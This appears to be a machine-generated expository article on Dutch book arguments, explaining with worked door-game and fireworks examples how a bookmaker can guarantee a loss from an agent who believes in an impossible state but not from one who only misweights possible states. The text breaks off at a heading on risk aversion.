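# Wrong likelihoods and impossible states: when a bookmaker can exploit an agent with a mistaken model

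## What is the difference between misweighting possible states and believing in an impossible one?

A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person would accept individually but that together guarantee them a loss. Philosophers and economists use Dutch books to examine rules for forming and revising beliefs. It counts in favour of a rule if breaking it exposes people to a Dutch book and following it protects them. The best-known arguments of this kind support the laws of probability and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

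Applying Bayes' rule requires a model of how the evidence comes about, and that model may be wrong. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) defines a model as misspecified when the process that really produces the data is not among those the agent (whoever holds the beliefs and takes the bets) considers. An agent with a misspecified model can do every calculation correctly and still end up with bad probabilities.

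Whether a bookmaker can exploit a bettor's wrong probabilities depends on how they are wrong. Suppose a car is behind one of three doors, A, B or C, and a host who never opens the car's door opens A. The bettors hear which door he opened but don't see what is behind it. Given how this host picks doors, the correct probabilities are now 0 for A, 2/3 for B and 1/3 for C. One bettor assigns 0 to A and 1/2 each to B and C. A second bettor thinks the host sometimes opens the car's door, so he assigns 0.02 to A, 0.66 to B and 0.32 to C. The second bettor is within two percentage points of the correct probability for every door, while the first is off by almost seventeen points on both B and C. Yet the results in *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification* (Catonini and Lanzani, 2022) imply that a bookmaker can take money for certain from the second bettor but not from the first.

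### Degrees of belief as betting prices

In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently proposed measuring belief by betting. Gillies describes the procedure in *The subjective theory*. Mr B names a number q, his betting quotient on some event. Ms A then chooses a stake S. Mr B pays her qS, and she pays him S if the event occurs. The stake may be negative, in which case he is in effect selling the bet. Because he has to name q before he knows which side of the bet he will be on, he has no reason to overstate or understate it, so q fairly measures how strongly he believes the event will happen. In an example from Hájek's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone who gives heads a probability of 1/2 values a bet that pays one dollar on heads at 50 cents.

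Money is an imperfect measure of what a bet is worth to someone. Hájek points out that a person who needs one more dollar for the bus home may gamble at odds that have little to do with his beliefs. Catonini and Lanzani set this problem aside by assuming a risk-neutral agent, who values every bet at its average payoff, weighted by his own probabilities. The bettors in the door game are all risk-neutral.

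Suppose someone gives probability 0.6 to rain tomorrow and also 0.6 to no rain. She will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it does not. Exactly one of the bets will pay, so she spends 1.20 dollars to get one dollar back and loses 20 cents whatever the weather. Each bet is fair according to her own probabilities. The loss comes from buying both, and it would disappear if her two probabilities added up to 1.

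Ramsey mentioned only in passing that a person with such beliefs could have "a book made against him". De Finetti called such beliefs incoherent in *La prévision* (1937). The general theorem is that if betting quotients violate the laws of probability, some set of bets at those quotients guarantees a loss. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that if the quotients obey the laws, no set of bets at those quotients guarantees a loss. Hájek insists that the argument needs both halves, because a guaranteed loss is a reason to obey the laws only if obeying them avoids it.

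Few philosophers now take the bookmaker literally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that a person with incoherent beliefs may never meet a clever bookmaker, and can always decline to bet. On a reading that Brian Skyrms and others trace back to Ramsey, the sure loss illustrates a fault in the person's beliefs that exists whether or not she bets. The woman in the rain example pays 1.20 dollars for a guaranteed dollar because it is split into two bets. Catonini and Lanzani also treat their bets as a way of exposing a flaw in reasoning.

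To test how an agent learns, and not just what it believes at a single moment, the bookmaker must offer some bets before the evidence arrives and others afterwards. Rescorla (2016), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, describes the result as a series of acceptable bets, offered at several times, that inflict a sure loss. Philosophers have mostly used such series to defend conditionalization, the rule that on learning E a person's new probability for X should be the old probability of X given E. In the usual argument, each state of the world determines what the agent will observe. Every piece of evidence then has probability 0 or 1 given the state, so an agent cannot consider the right possibilities but weight them wrongly. Catonini and Lanzani drop this restriction. In their framework, the same state can lead to different evidence with different probabilities, and an agent can be mistaken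 about those probabilities.

### The three-door game

Their door game is a variant of the Monty Hall problem, the puzzle in which a contestant picks a door and the host opens another one to reveal a goat. Here the contestant's door stays secret. Someone draws a door d at random, each with probability 1/3, and tells only the host. The host then steps backwards from d through the cycle a-b-c and opens the first door that does not hide the car. (Capital letters stand for where the car is, small letters for the door that is drawn or opened.)

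If the car is behind B, for instance, the host proceeds as follows:

- When d is a, the door before it in the cycle is c. It has no car, so he opens c.
- When d is b, the door before it is a, and he opens a.
- When d is c, the door before it is b. The car is there, so he skips to a.

He therefore opens a with probability 2/3 and c with probability 1/3, and never opens b. The same reasoning, applied to the other two positions of the car, gives the rest of the table.

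| Car is behind | Host opens a | Host opens b | Host opens c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| B | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| C | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

The three positions of the car are the *states*, which the agent bets on. A *contingency* is a situation the agent can be in after receiving evidence, here the news that a particular door is open. Each entry in the table is a *likelihood*, the probability p(h|s) of a contingency h given a state s. These are the true likelihoods, produced by the host's actual procedure. A zero marks an *impossible state*. For example, once a is open, A is impossible because the host would never have opened a under A.

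The agent's probabilities before the evidence are his *prior*, and those after it his *posterior*. Bayes' rule connects them:

posterior of s = p(h|s) × prior of s, divided by the sum of p(h|s′) × prior of s′ over all states s′

With a uniform prior of 1/3 on each door, multiplying each prior by the probability that the host opens a gives 0 for A, 2/9 for B and 1/9 for C. Dividing by their sum, 1/3, gives the correct belief, (0, 2/3, 1/3). B is more likely than C because the host opens a twice as often when the car is behind B as when it is behind C.

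### Two bettors with wrong likelihoods

The first bettor shares the uniform prior and knows that the car cannot be behind the open door. He misses that the host's choice of door carries information about the other two. He treats the host as equally likely to open either door without the car, which replaces every 2/3 and 1/3 in the table with 1/2. Bayes' rule then gives him the posterior (0, 1/2, 1/2). Catonini and Lanzani call his mistake correlation neglect.

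He is *misweighting* the possible states. The *support* of a belief is the set of states to which it gives positive probability. His support, B and C, is correct, but the relative probabilities he gives those states are wrong. Misweighting can be much worse than this. Catonini and Lanzani describe another agent who remembers from the original Monty Hall problem that the car is less likely to be behind the contestant's own door. He correctly works out that once a is open, the secret door d is b with probability 2/3, and concludes that B is less likely than C. He has ranked the two doors in the wrong order, though his support is still correct.

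The second bettor believes that the host sometimes mistakenly opens the door with the car. Say he thinks the host opens a with probability 0.02 under A, 0.66 under B and 0.32 under C, and so on round the cycle. If the host opens a, Bayes' rule takes him from the uniform prior to (0.02, 0.66, 0.32). He now gives positive probability to A, which the evidence has ruled out. This bettor does not appear in Catonini and Lanzani's paper, but they describe this kind of error in general terms as the more radical form of misspecification. His odds of B against C are 33 to 16, close to the true 2 to 1, so his belief is wrong almost entirely because it gives A probability 0.02.

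| Belief after a opens | A | B | C | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | none |
| First bettor | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | misweights the possible states |
| Second bettor | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.32 | believes in an impossible state |

Both bettors apply Bayes' rule correctly, but to the wrong likelihoods. Their errors differ in more than size, because a different prior would make the first bettor's posterior correct, while no prior would make the second's correct. If the first bettor had started out thinking C twice as likely as B, he would be right to hold (0, 1/2, 1/2) once a is open, since the true likelihoods favour B by two to one and the two factors cancel. The second bettor still thinks A is possible, but however probable A seemed at the start, multiplying by its true likelihood of 0 gives 0.

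### Two kinds of book

Catonini and Lanzani consider a bookmaker who follows an agent through the game and offers at most one bet in each contingency. They write g(s|h) for the amount that the bet offered in contingency h pays the agent if the state is s. A negative amount is a loss. One bet per contingency is enough, because a risk-neutral agent who would accept two bets separately would also accept their sum. The bets concern only the state, here the position of the car, and not which door the host will open.

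A *learning path* is the sequence of contingencies that the agent passes through, for example from the start of the game to the opening of a. A *sure-loss book* is a set of bets, all of which the agent accepts, that never gains him anything and sometimes costs him something, whatever the state and whatever evidence arrives. In symbols, for every state s and every path l that can occur under s,

Σ g(s|h) ≤ 0, summing over the contingencies h on path l,

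with a strict inequality for at least one state and one path. An *expected-loss book* meets a weaker condition. Its average payoff to the agent under the true likelihoods is never positive in any state and is negative in some. For every state s,

Σ p(h|s) g(s|h) ≤ 0, summing over all contingencies h,

with a strict inequality for at least one state. (Catonini and Lanzani's own names are "deterministic Dutch book" for the sure-loss book and plain "Dutch book" for the expected-loss book.)

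Suppose the bookmaker in the door game can offer one bet at the start and another after a door opens. For each position of the car, either of two doors may open, so a sure-loss book has to satisfy six inequalities. If the car is behind B, for example, the agent must not make a net gain on the opening bet combined with either the bet after a or the bet after c. An expected-loss book has to satisfy only three inequalities, one for the agent's average result at each position of the car. Suppose there is no opening bet and, with the car behind B, the agent loses 2 when a opens and wins 1 when c opens. His average under B is 2/3 × (−2) + 1/3 × 1 = −1, which satisfies the expected-loss inequality for that state. These bets can't be part of a sure-loss book, because the agent profits when c opens.

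Every sure-loss book is also an expected-loss book, since amounts that are never positive cannot have a positive average. The converse is false, as the example with B shows. Checking whether a set of bets is an expected-loss book requires the actual numbers in the host's likelihood table, while checking for a sure-loss book requires only knowing which entries are zero. Because no path under A runs through a, the amount g(A|a) appears in none of the six inequalities, so the bookmaker can promise as much as she likes there. The bet against the second bettor relies on this freedom.

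"Sure loss" slightly overstates the case, since the agent may break even on some paths. In Hájek's vocabulary a set of bets that can at best break even and may lose is a "semi-Dutch book", and with books of that sort a good deal turns on how the agent treats a bet that he values at exactly zero. Catonini and Lanzani stipulate that he declines it. An agent with belief μ accepts a bet γ only if

Σ μ(s) γ(s) > 0, summing over all states s.

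The sole exception is the null bet, which pays zero in every state and stands for the bookmaker offering nothing.

Without this rule, the bookmaker could exploit someone who is certain, before any door opens, that the car is not behind C. He could offer that person a bet that pays nothing under A or B and loses 10 under C. The person would value the bet at zero, and if he took it, he would have accepted a sure-loss book before learning anything. The same would be true of anyone who gives probability zero to a state that is still possible, however carefully he updated afterwards, so the test would no longer measure how well people update. Abner Shimony argued in 1955 that being open to such bets is irrational, and that a person should therefore be certain only of what the evidence entails. But Hájek notes that this demand conflicts with conditionalization, which makes a person certain of whatever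 he has learned, even though it is not a logical truth.

The stricter rule doesn't protect people whose beliefs are incoherent in the old sense. The woman in the rain example accepted two bets that she valued at exactly zero, and she would turn them down under this rule. But if the bookmaker lowers the price of each bet from 60 to 59 cents, she expects to gain a cent on each, so she takes both and loses 18 cents instead of 20.

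Under Catonini and Lanzani's main result about certain losses, an agent who gives no probability to impossible states is safe from every sure-loss book if and only if he updates by Bayes' rule. The likelihoods he uses need not be the true ones, though a bookmaker who knows the true ones can still beat him on average. An agent who gives positive probability to an impossible state can be made to lose for certain, because a bookmaker can offer him a large enough payout on that state and collect her profit in the states that remain possible.

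## Why does misweighting the possible states not lead to a certain loss?

When a opens, the first bettor's probabilities for A, B and C are (0, 1/2, 1/2), so he accepts a bet only if its payoffs under B and C add up to more than zero. At least one of those payoffs must therefore be positive. Suppose he takes a bet that wins him 11 if the car is behind C and loses him 10 if it is behind B. By the correct probabilities, he loses 3 on average. But the loss is not certain, because the car may be behind C, in which case he wins 11.

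The same holds for any agent whose support contains only possible states. A bet that he values above zero must pay him something in at least one state in his support, and that state may be the true one. If he weights the states badly, he will accept worse bets, but he could still win each of them.

That rules out a certain loss if the bookmaker offers bets only after a door opens, since each learning path then contains a single bet. But she could also offer a bet before any door opens, and the bettor's loss on it could cancel a later win. To cancel the 11 above, she could open with a bet that costs him 11 under C. He will accept it only if it pays him more than 11 in total under A and B, and she then has to win that money back after a door opens.

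To see that she cannot, add up the bettor's net results, opening bet plus later bet, over the six combinations of car position and open door that can occur. Their sum is

2 × [g(A|start) + g(B|start) + g(C|start)] + [g(B|a) + g(C|a)] + [g(A|b) + g(C|b)] + [g(A|c) + g(B|c)]

The first bettor gives the three doors equal probability at the start and the two remaining doors equal probability later. Each bracket is therefore positive if he accepted a bet at that point, and zero if the bookmaker offered none. If he accepted any bet, the six results add up to more than zero, so at least one of them is a gain, which a sure-loss book doesn't allow. This argument doesn't use the true likelihoods of 2/3 and 1/3.

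### Three equivalent conditions

Catonini and Lanzani generalize this in their Theorem 1, which covers any finite number of states and contingencies. They assume throughout that in every contingency the agent gives probability 1 to the states that are still possible there. Call this the support condition. Under it, the following are equivalent:

1. The agent's beliefs are Bayes-plausible.
2. He updates by Bayes' rule whenever he can, using some likelihoods, which may or may not be the true ones.
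3. He will not accept any sure-loss book.

Beliefs are *Bayes-plausible* if the belief held now is a weighted average of the beliefs that may be held next, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. (The words "whenever he can" allow for evidence that the agent thought had no chance of arriving. Bayes' rule would then require dividing by zero, so it places no restriction on what he believes next.)

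In the door game, consider a bettor who gives probability x to B and 1 − x to C when a opens, and treats the other doors in the same way round the cycle:

| Door opened | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0 | x | 1 − x |
| b | 1 − x | 0 | x |
| c | x | 1 − x | 0 |
| Average | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

With equal weights, the three posteriors average to the uniform prior for every x between 0 and 1. The correct bettor has x = 2/3, the first bettor has x = 1/2, and the agent who ranks B and C in the wrong order has an x below 1/2. All three values are in this range, so none of these bettors will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

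Economists often use "Bayes-plausible" more narrowly. In *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a distribution of posteriors is Bayes-plausible if the expected posterior equals the prior, so the weights must be the probabilities with which the posteriors occur. For Theorem 1, any weights that give back the prior will do. If the car were always behind B, the host would open a two times in three and c one time in three, and the first bettor's posteriors would average (1/6, 1/2, 1/3) in the long run. They are still Bayes-plausible in Catonini and Lanzani's sense, because equal weights give back his prior.

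It is easy to get from Bayes' rule to such an average: the weights are the agent's own probabilities for each piece of evidence. To go the other way, suppose suitable weights exist and define

likelihood of h given s = weight of h × probability of s in h ÷ probability of s now

for each state s that he now believes in. For a given s, these numbers add up to 1 over the contingencies that may come next, because the later beliefs average to the present one. Applying Bayes' rule with them produces the later beliefs. For the first bettor, the likelihood of a given B comes out as 1/3 × 1/2 ÷ 1/3 = 1/2, which is the wrong likelihood he started with.

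Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, proves a closely related result about changes of mind that don't obviously come from learning a proposition. A person who sees a piece of furniture in a dim room may shift her probabilities for its colour without being able to state what she has learned. Huttegger shows that a prior is a weighted average of the possible posteriors if and only if the shift can be represented as learning some proposition, perhaps one she can't put into words. The proof gives each pair of a state and a posterior a probability equal to the posterior's weight times the state's probability under that posterior.

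### How Bayes' rule protects the agent

Any set of bets that the agent accepts has a contingency where the bookmaker offers him a non-null bet for the first time on that path.

1. He values this bet above zero, since he accepts it.
2. He will value each later bet at zero or more when the time comes, or he would refuse it.
3. Because he updates by Bayes' rule, his expectation now of what a later bet will pay is an average of the values he will give it in the contingencies where it may arise. None of these is negative, so he expects a gain from all the bets together.
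4. An average can be positive only if some of the amounts in it are positive. So there is a combination of a state and a learning path, with positive probability in his model, that gives him a net gain.
5. At the end of that path he still gives the state positive probability. By the support condition, the state is possible there, so the combination can really occur.

He therefore gains in at least one real case, so the bets are not a sure-loss book. Steps 1 to 4 hold even if the numbers in his model are wrong. The true likelihoods enter only at step 5, which depends only on which of them are zero.

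The second bettor passes the first four steps. His posteriors after the three doors are (0.02, 0.66, 0.32), (0.32, 0.02, 0.66) and (0.66, 0.32, 0.02), which average to 1/3 for each door. He therefore expects a gain from any bets he accepts. But his model gives a total probability of 0.02 to the car being behind the door that the host opens, which never happens. A bookmaker can beat him with bets that together make him a profit only in that case.

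Catonini and Lanzani write in their abstract that Bayes' rule is necessary and sufficient for avoiding deterministic Dutch books, even with misspecified likelihoods. They state the support condition only in the body of the paper. Without that condition, the second bettor is a counterexample to the claim.

In some settings the condition holds automatically. Catonini and Lanzani describe a startup that treats its milestones as independent, although each success makes the next more likely. Good and bad firms can both produce any sequence of successes and failures, so no sequence rules out either state. The startup's likelihoods are wrong from the second milestone on, but it updates by Bayes' rule, and a bookmaker cannot force it into a certain loss.

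### A bettor whose beliefs do not average out

The theorem also implies that a bookmaker can beat anyone whose present belief is not an average of the next ones. Catonini and Lanzani's example is Larry, who wants to see the New Year's fireworks. They will be at the main square, the marina or the central park, and he takes the first bus that comes, which goes to one of these places. In the example, a version of "Murphy's law" holds, so the bus never goes to the right place. Before leaving, Larry gives the marina probability 2/3 and the other two places 1/6 each. After he arrives at one place and finds no fireworks, he gives each of the remaining two 1/2.

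His probability for the marina will be 1/2 if the bus goes to the square or the park, and 0 if it goes to the marina. No average of these numbers can equal his current probability of 2/3, because none exceeds 1/2. The bookmaker exploits the drop by letting him bet on the marina now and against it later. In one version of Catonini and Lanzani's bets, Larry wins 11 if the fireworks are at the marina and loses 20 if they are not. He values this bet at 2/3 × 11 − 1/3 × 20 = 2/3 and accepts. If the bus takes him to the square or the park, she offers him a second bet, in which he loses 12 if the fireworks are at the marina and wins 20 if they are at the other remaining place. He values this bet at 4 and accepts. If the bus goes to the marina, she offers nothing.

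| Fireworks | Bus goes to | First bet | Second bet | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marina | Square or park | +11 | −12 | −1 |
| Square | Park | −20 | +20 | 0 |
| Square | Marina | −20 | none | −20 |
| Park | Square | −20 | +20 | 0 |
| Park | Marina | −20 | none | −20 |

Larry never gains and sometimes loses. With the same later beliefs, he would have been safe if he had initially given each of the three places a probability of at most 1/2, because his starting belief would then be a weighted average of his later ones.

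The general proof uses Farkas' lemma, a result about systems of linear inequalities. With three states, the proof can be pictured using a triangle in which each point is a belief and each corner is certainty in one state. Larry's three later beliefs are the midpoints of the sides, and their weighted averages fill the smaller triangle between them. His present belief lies outside this smaller triangle, towards the marina corner, so a straight line can separate it from all three later beliefs. With more states, a plane or hyperplane replaces the line.

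A separating line corresponds to a bet y that the agent values below zero now but at zero or more in every contingency that may come next. The bookmaker now offers him the reverse of y minus a small charge of 2ε, and later offers him y plus a bonus of ε. If ε is small enough, he accepts both. The bet y and its reverse cancel, so he loses ε whatever happens.

For Larry, y can be a bet that costs him 12 if the fireworks are at the marina and pays him 12 if they are elsewhere. With ε = 1, his first bet then pays him 10 if they are at the marina and costs him 14 otherwise, and he values it at 2. The second bet costs him 11 if they are at the marina and pays him 13 otherwise, and he values it at 1 or more wherever the bus takes him. Together, the two bets lose him exactly 1 in every case. This half of the theorem does not need the support condition, because he loses this amount in every state,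 possible or not.

The example works only because Larry can never find the fireworks. If the bus sometimes went to the right place and he believed what he saw there, he might become certain of any of the three places. Every starting belief is an average of those three certainties, so the bookmaker could no longer guarantee him a loss. For example, if the bus takes him to the marina and the fireworks are there, he wins the first bet and will refuse any later bet that would take the money back. Catonini and Lanzani point out that, with one round of evidence, any agent who might learn the state, whichever it is, is safe from sure-loss books. This holds whatever he would believe after less conclusive evidence, so immunity to such books is a weak test of how someone learns.

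### Wrong likelihoods that still lead to a loss

Larry may have used Bayes' rule to reach his beliefs under Murphy's law. Suppose he does not know about the law and thinks that if the fireworks are at the marina, the bus will go there with probability 3/4 and to the square or the park with probability 1/8 each. If they are at the square or the park, he thinks the bus is equally likely to go to either wrong place. If the bus takes him to the park and he finds nothing, multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 2/3 × 1/8 = 1/12 for the marina and 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12 for the square, so each has probability 1/2. The calculation for the other two destinations is the same.

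This Larry is a consistent Bayesian, and after every bus ride he gives probability only to places where the fireworks may be. He still accepts the bets in the table because he expects to gain 2 from them. He thinks there is an even chance that the bus will take him to the fireworks at the marina and he will keep his 11, but this never happens.

Theorem 1 is still correct, because its second condition is stricter than the phrase "Bayes' rule with some likelihoods" suggests. Catonini and Lanzani's definition requires the agent's likelihoods to add up to 1 over the contingencies that can really occur, and Larry has given some probability to one that cannot. So a misspecified Bayesian is safe from a certain loss if he has the wrong probabilities for the right set of possible evidence and believes only in possible states after each piece of evidence. He may not be safe if he also gives probability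 to evidence that cannot occur.

This also explains an apparent conflict with Molavi (2025), who asks in *Misspecified Bayesianism* which posteriors an outside observer could attribute to Bayesian updating with a wrong model. If there are finitely many states and the prior gives each one positive probability, the observer could attribute almost any posteriors to such updating. The posteriors have to average to the prior (Bayes-plausibility) only if the model is correct. Molavi's wrong models may include signals that never arrive, and these can make up whatever is missing from the average, as the imagined trip to the fireworks does for Larry.

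### From conditionalization to noisy evidence

David Lewis devised the first Dutch book argument about updating. Paul Teller published it in 1973, crediting Lewis, and Lewis's own version appeared in 1999. In the argument, a person learns which one of several mutually exclusive propositions is true.

Suppose a man gives E probability 1/2 and gives X probability 0.8 given E, but would give X only 0.6 if he learned E. A bookmaker sells him a bet for 79 cents that pays a dollar if X is true, and she refunds the price if E is false. If he learns E, she buys the bet back for 61 cents, so he loses 18 cents whether or not X is true. If E is false, he breaks even, but a small side bet on E can spread the loss to that case. Lewis had shown that only conditionalization avoids such sure losses, and Skyrms (1993), in *Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments*, notes the converse, that a person with coherent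 beliefs who conditionalizes is safe from them.

Catonini and Lanzani use this argument for the half of Theorem 1 that says Bayes' rule protects an agent from a certain loss. An agent who updates by Bayes' rule, whatever likelihoods he uses, is in effect conditionalizing a joint belief about states and learning paths. If no bets on states and paths together can guarantee him a loss, then bets on states alone cannot either.

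The other half needed a new proof. In Lewis's argument, the bookmaker calls off the first bet if E is false, so she needs a second bet only if E is true. She cannot do this with Larry, because her bets concern only where the fireworks are and she cannot refund his stake according to where the bus goes. If he has bet on the marina, that bet is still open whether he ends up at the square or at the park. To be sure of a profit, she has to find a first bet that she can offset in every contingency, even though his beliefs will differ between them. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such a bet exists.

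Pettigrew's *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false* (2020) had already used a separating hyperplane in this way. It builds on Rescorla's *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization*, which drops Lewis's assumption that whatever a person becomes certain of is true. Pettigrew's Weak General Reflection Principle requires a person's present probabilities to be a weighted average of the probabilities she might have later, which is the same condition as Bayes-plausibility. He proves that a person will accept bets that lose her money in every possible world if and only if she violates this principle.

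Conditionalization follows from this principle. Suppose a person will become certain of exactly one of the mutually exclusive propositions E1 to En. Only one of her possible posteriors gives E1 any probability, and it gives E1 probability 1, so the weight on that posterior must equal her present probability for E1. The same is true of the other propositions. Once the weights are fixed, each posterior with a positive weight must be her present belief conditional on what she learned. The principle is less restrictive when the evidence is noisy. In the door game, the posteriors overlap, since B is possible after both a and c, and their weighted average equals the prior for every x. The bookmaker can therefore exploit a wrong conditional probability in Lewis's setting, but not the first bettor's wrong value of x.

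Pettigrew's theorem does not cover the door game because he counts a set of bets as a sure loss only if it loses in every combination of a world and a posterior. The door game has nine such combinations, one for each pairing of a car position and an open door, and three of them never occur. Catonini and Lanzani check only the six that can occur. The second bettor satisfies Pettigrew's principle, so no set of bets they would accept loses in all nine combinations, but one does lose in all six possible ones. When no discovery rules out any state, the two definitions of a sure loss agree, and Pettigrew's theorem gives Catonini and Lanzani's result for a single round of evidence.

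Pettigrew's Strong General Reflection Principle requires every weight to be positive. According to part II(a) of his theorem, anyone who violates this principle will accept bets that cannot gain her anything and may lose her something, where the later bet is the same whatever she learns. Catonini and Lanzani remark that this fails when discoveries rule out states. A woman who is certain that a coin under a cup shows heads, and is about to lift the cup, will afterwards be certain of heads or certain of tails. Her present belief puts weight 1 on the first of these later beliefs and weight 0 on the second, so she violates the principle. But she will accept a bet now only if it pays her under heads, and the same is true after she sees heads. The two bets together therefore pay her under heads, so she will not accept a pair that cannot gain her anything.

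Part II(a) fails more widely than their remark suggests. In part II(b), Pettigrew proves that people who satisfy the strong principle are safe from these books, but the proof never uses the assumption that the weights are positive, so it applies to everyone who satisfies the weak principle. Part II(a) is therefore false of anyone who satisfies the weak principle but violates the strong one, even if no discovery rules out a state. Theorem 1 is unaffected, since Bayes-plausibility allows weights of zero.

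### Is a failure to average always a fault?

Pettigrew also argues for the weak principle without appealing to money. He proves that a person violates it if and only if some other set of present and later probabilities would have been more accurate in total, whatever the truth and whichever posterior she ended up with. Larry's probability for the marina, for example, starts at 2/3 and falls to 1/2 if the bus goes to the park. If he had held 7/12 both times, the total inaccuracy of his marina probabilities, measured by squared error, would have been 0.347 instead of 0.361 with the fireworks at the marina, and 0.681 instead of 0.694 with them elsewhere.

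Many philosophers nevertheless doubt that a rational person must always expect her later beliefs to average to her present ones. Rescorla notes that Dutch books spread over time are especially controversial, partly because they also seem to support implausible conclusions. Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 that a person's probability for a claim, given that she will later assign it probability r, should be r. David Christensen offers the counterexample of someone who has just taken a drug that will make him confident he can fly. He should not become more confident of it now, though a bookmaker who knew about the drug could profit from the change in his confidence.

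Pettigrew replies that his principle judges the present and later beliefs together, and that here they are jointly irrational because the later belief is irrational. Suppose instead that the same evidence permits two beliefs, and a person knows that she tends towards the more extreme one in the evening, when she is stressed, and the more moderate one after a night's sleep. Each belief is reasonable and she learns nothing overnight, yet she violates the principle, and Pettigrew has no firm view on whether she is irrational. The bettors in the door game change their minds only because a door opens, so neither the drug case nor the sleep case is a reason to excuse them from the test.

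## How does a bookmaker profit from belief in an impossible state?

When the host opens a, the second bettor gives probability 0.02 to the car being behind A, although it cannot be there. The bookmaker offers him a bet that pays him 50 if the car is behind A and costs him 1 if it is behind B or C. He values this bet at 0.02 × 50 − 0.98 × 1 = 0.02, so he accepts it. The car is behind B or C, so he loses 1.

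More generally, suppose an agent gives probability e to an impossible state, and the bookmaker offers him a gain of M in that state and a loss of 1 in all the others. He accepts if

e × M − (1 − e) > 0, which means M > (1 − e)/e

With e = 0.02, the threshold is 49. At exactly 49, the agent would value the bet at zero and decline it, but he would accept it at any larger payout, which the bookmaker never has to pay. If the evidence has ruled out several states, she can promise M in each of them, and e is then their total probability. How the agent divides the rest of his probability among the possible states doesn't matter, because he loses the same amount in all of them.

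Catonini and Lanzani give this argument in one sentence after their Theorem 1, letting the payout on the impossible state be arbitrarily high. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024), a paper on language models, describes the same kind of bet about a logical truth. If a model is less than certain of "p or not p", a bookmaker can offer it an "astronomical reward" for betting against that sentence, and a model that maximizes its expected gain should accept.

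Winning 50 or losing 1 is the same as paying 1 for a lottery ticket that returns 51 if the car is behind A. That is just under 2 cents per dollar of prize, and the second bettor thinks 2 cents is the fair price. Once a is open, the ticket is worthless, so he loses whatever he pays for it. *A Dutch Book theorem for partial subjective probability* (2014) uses this kind of one-ticket book against anyone who would pay a positive price for a bet on a contradiction. The claim that the car is behind A is not a contradiction, but the host's procedure makes it just as certain to be false.

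### A loss at every door

The second bettor makes the corresponding mistake when the host opens b or c, so the bookmaker can offer him the corresponding bet.

| Door opened | Car behind A | Car behind B | Car behind C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | +50 | −1 | −1 |
| b | −1 | +50 | −1 |
| c | −1 | −1 | +50 |

He wins only in the three combinations that never occur, and he loses 1 in each of the six that do. The bets therefore form a sure-loss book, and unlike the book against Larry, it needs no opening bet.

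The bookmaker can do this to a man who updates by Bayes' rule. His three posteriors average to his uniform prior, so his beliefs are Bayes-plausible. His likelihoods also add up to 1 over doors that the host really does open. For a car behind A, he thinks the host opens a, b and c with probabilities 0.02, 0.32 and 0.66. Unlike Larry, he expects only evidence that can arrive. He therefore meets the first two conditions of Theorem 1, and he violates only the support condition.

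His probabilities after a door opens also obey the laws of probability, which by the theorem of Kemeny and Lehman should protect him from any guaranteed loss. But a loss is guaranteed in the theorem's sense only if he loses in every case, including A, where he wins 50. Susan Vineberg notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Dutch Book Arguments* that the theorem is false on one reading of "sure loss", because a person who gives positive probability to a known falsehood is open to such a loss. A possible response is to count only losses that do not depend on contingent facts. This would exclude the second bettor's loss, which depends on how this particular host chooses doors. Catonini and Lanzani do count it, because they check only the combinations that the host's procedure allows.

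The fault after a opens comes from one number, the likelihood of 0.02 that he gives to a under A, which should be zero. If he corrected this likelihood for all three doors and split each spare 0.02 equally between the other two, his posterior after a would be (0, 0.67, 0.33). He would still weight B and C very slightly wrong, but no bookmaker could force him into a certain loss.

Bayes' rule cannot make the correction for him, because it multiplies the prior of A by the likelihood he supplies, and the product of two positive numbers is positive. Collecting more evidence does not bring his probability for A to zero either. Suppose the car stays where it is, someone draws a new secret door, and the host opens a for a second time. The bettor multiplies by his likelihoods again, which gives weights of 0.0004, 0.4356 and 0.1024 for A, B and C, and his probability for A falls to about 0.0007. The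 bookmaker's old offer of 50 no longer tempts him, but an offer of 1,346 does.

### Why the payout has to be large

The less the agent believes in the impossible state, the more the bookmaker has to promise him.

| Probability of the impossible state | Payout needed for a loss of 1 |
| --- | --- |
| 1/2 | more than 1 |
| 1/10 | more than 9 |
| 1/50 | more than 49 |
| 1/1,000 | more than 999 |
| 1/1,000,000 | more than 999,999 |

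The first bettor gives A probability zero, so no payout is large enough for him. He values the bet at −1 whether it promises fifty or fifty million. An agent who gives A a probability of one in a million is much closer to the first bettor than to the second, but will still accept the bet if the payout is high enough. Catonini and Lanzani need arbitrarily high payouts because their claim covers every positive probability, however small.

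Only the ratio of the payout to the loss has to be large. The bookmaker could offer the second bettor 50 cents against 1 cent, and he would accept for the same reason as before. This matters if there is a largest payout K that he will believe in. She cannot then promise more than K, but she can ask for less in return. If he is to lose L in the possible states, he accepts as long as e × K > (1 − e) × L, so his certain loss stays below

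e × K/(1 − e)

Suppose the agent believes in payouts of up to 1,000. The bookmaker can take almost 20.41 from him if e = 0.02, about 1 if e = 0.001, and about a tenth of a cent if e is one in a million. For small e, the loss is nearly proportional to e. With a capped payout, the agent is therefore still certain to lose, but he loses little if his belief in the impossible state is slight.

If he thinks she can pay at most K on a single game, she gains nothing by splitting the offer into several bets on A, because their payouts add up. But she can do the same after the next game. If there is no cap, she can scale up both sides of the bet until he loses everything he owns. Catonini and Lanzani make a similar remark about average losses in the door game. If nothing limits what the two sides can owe each other, any discrepancy in the agent's beliefs lets the bookmaker make an unlimited expected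 profit. Under limited liability, her expected profit grows with the discrepancy.

### Risk aversion and bounded utility

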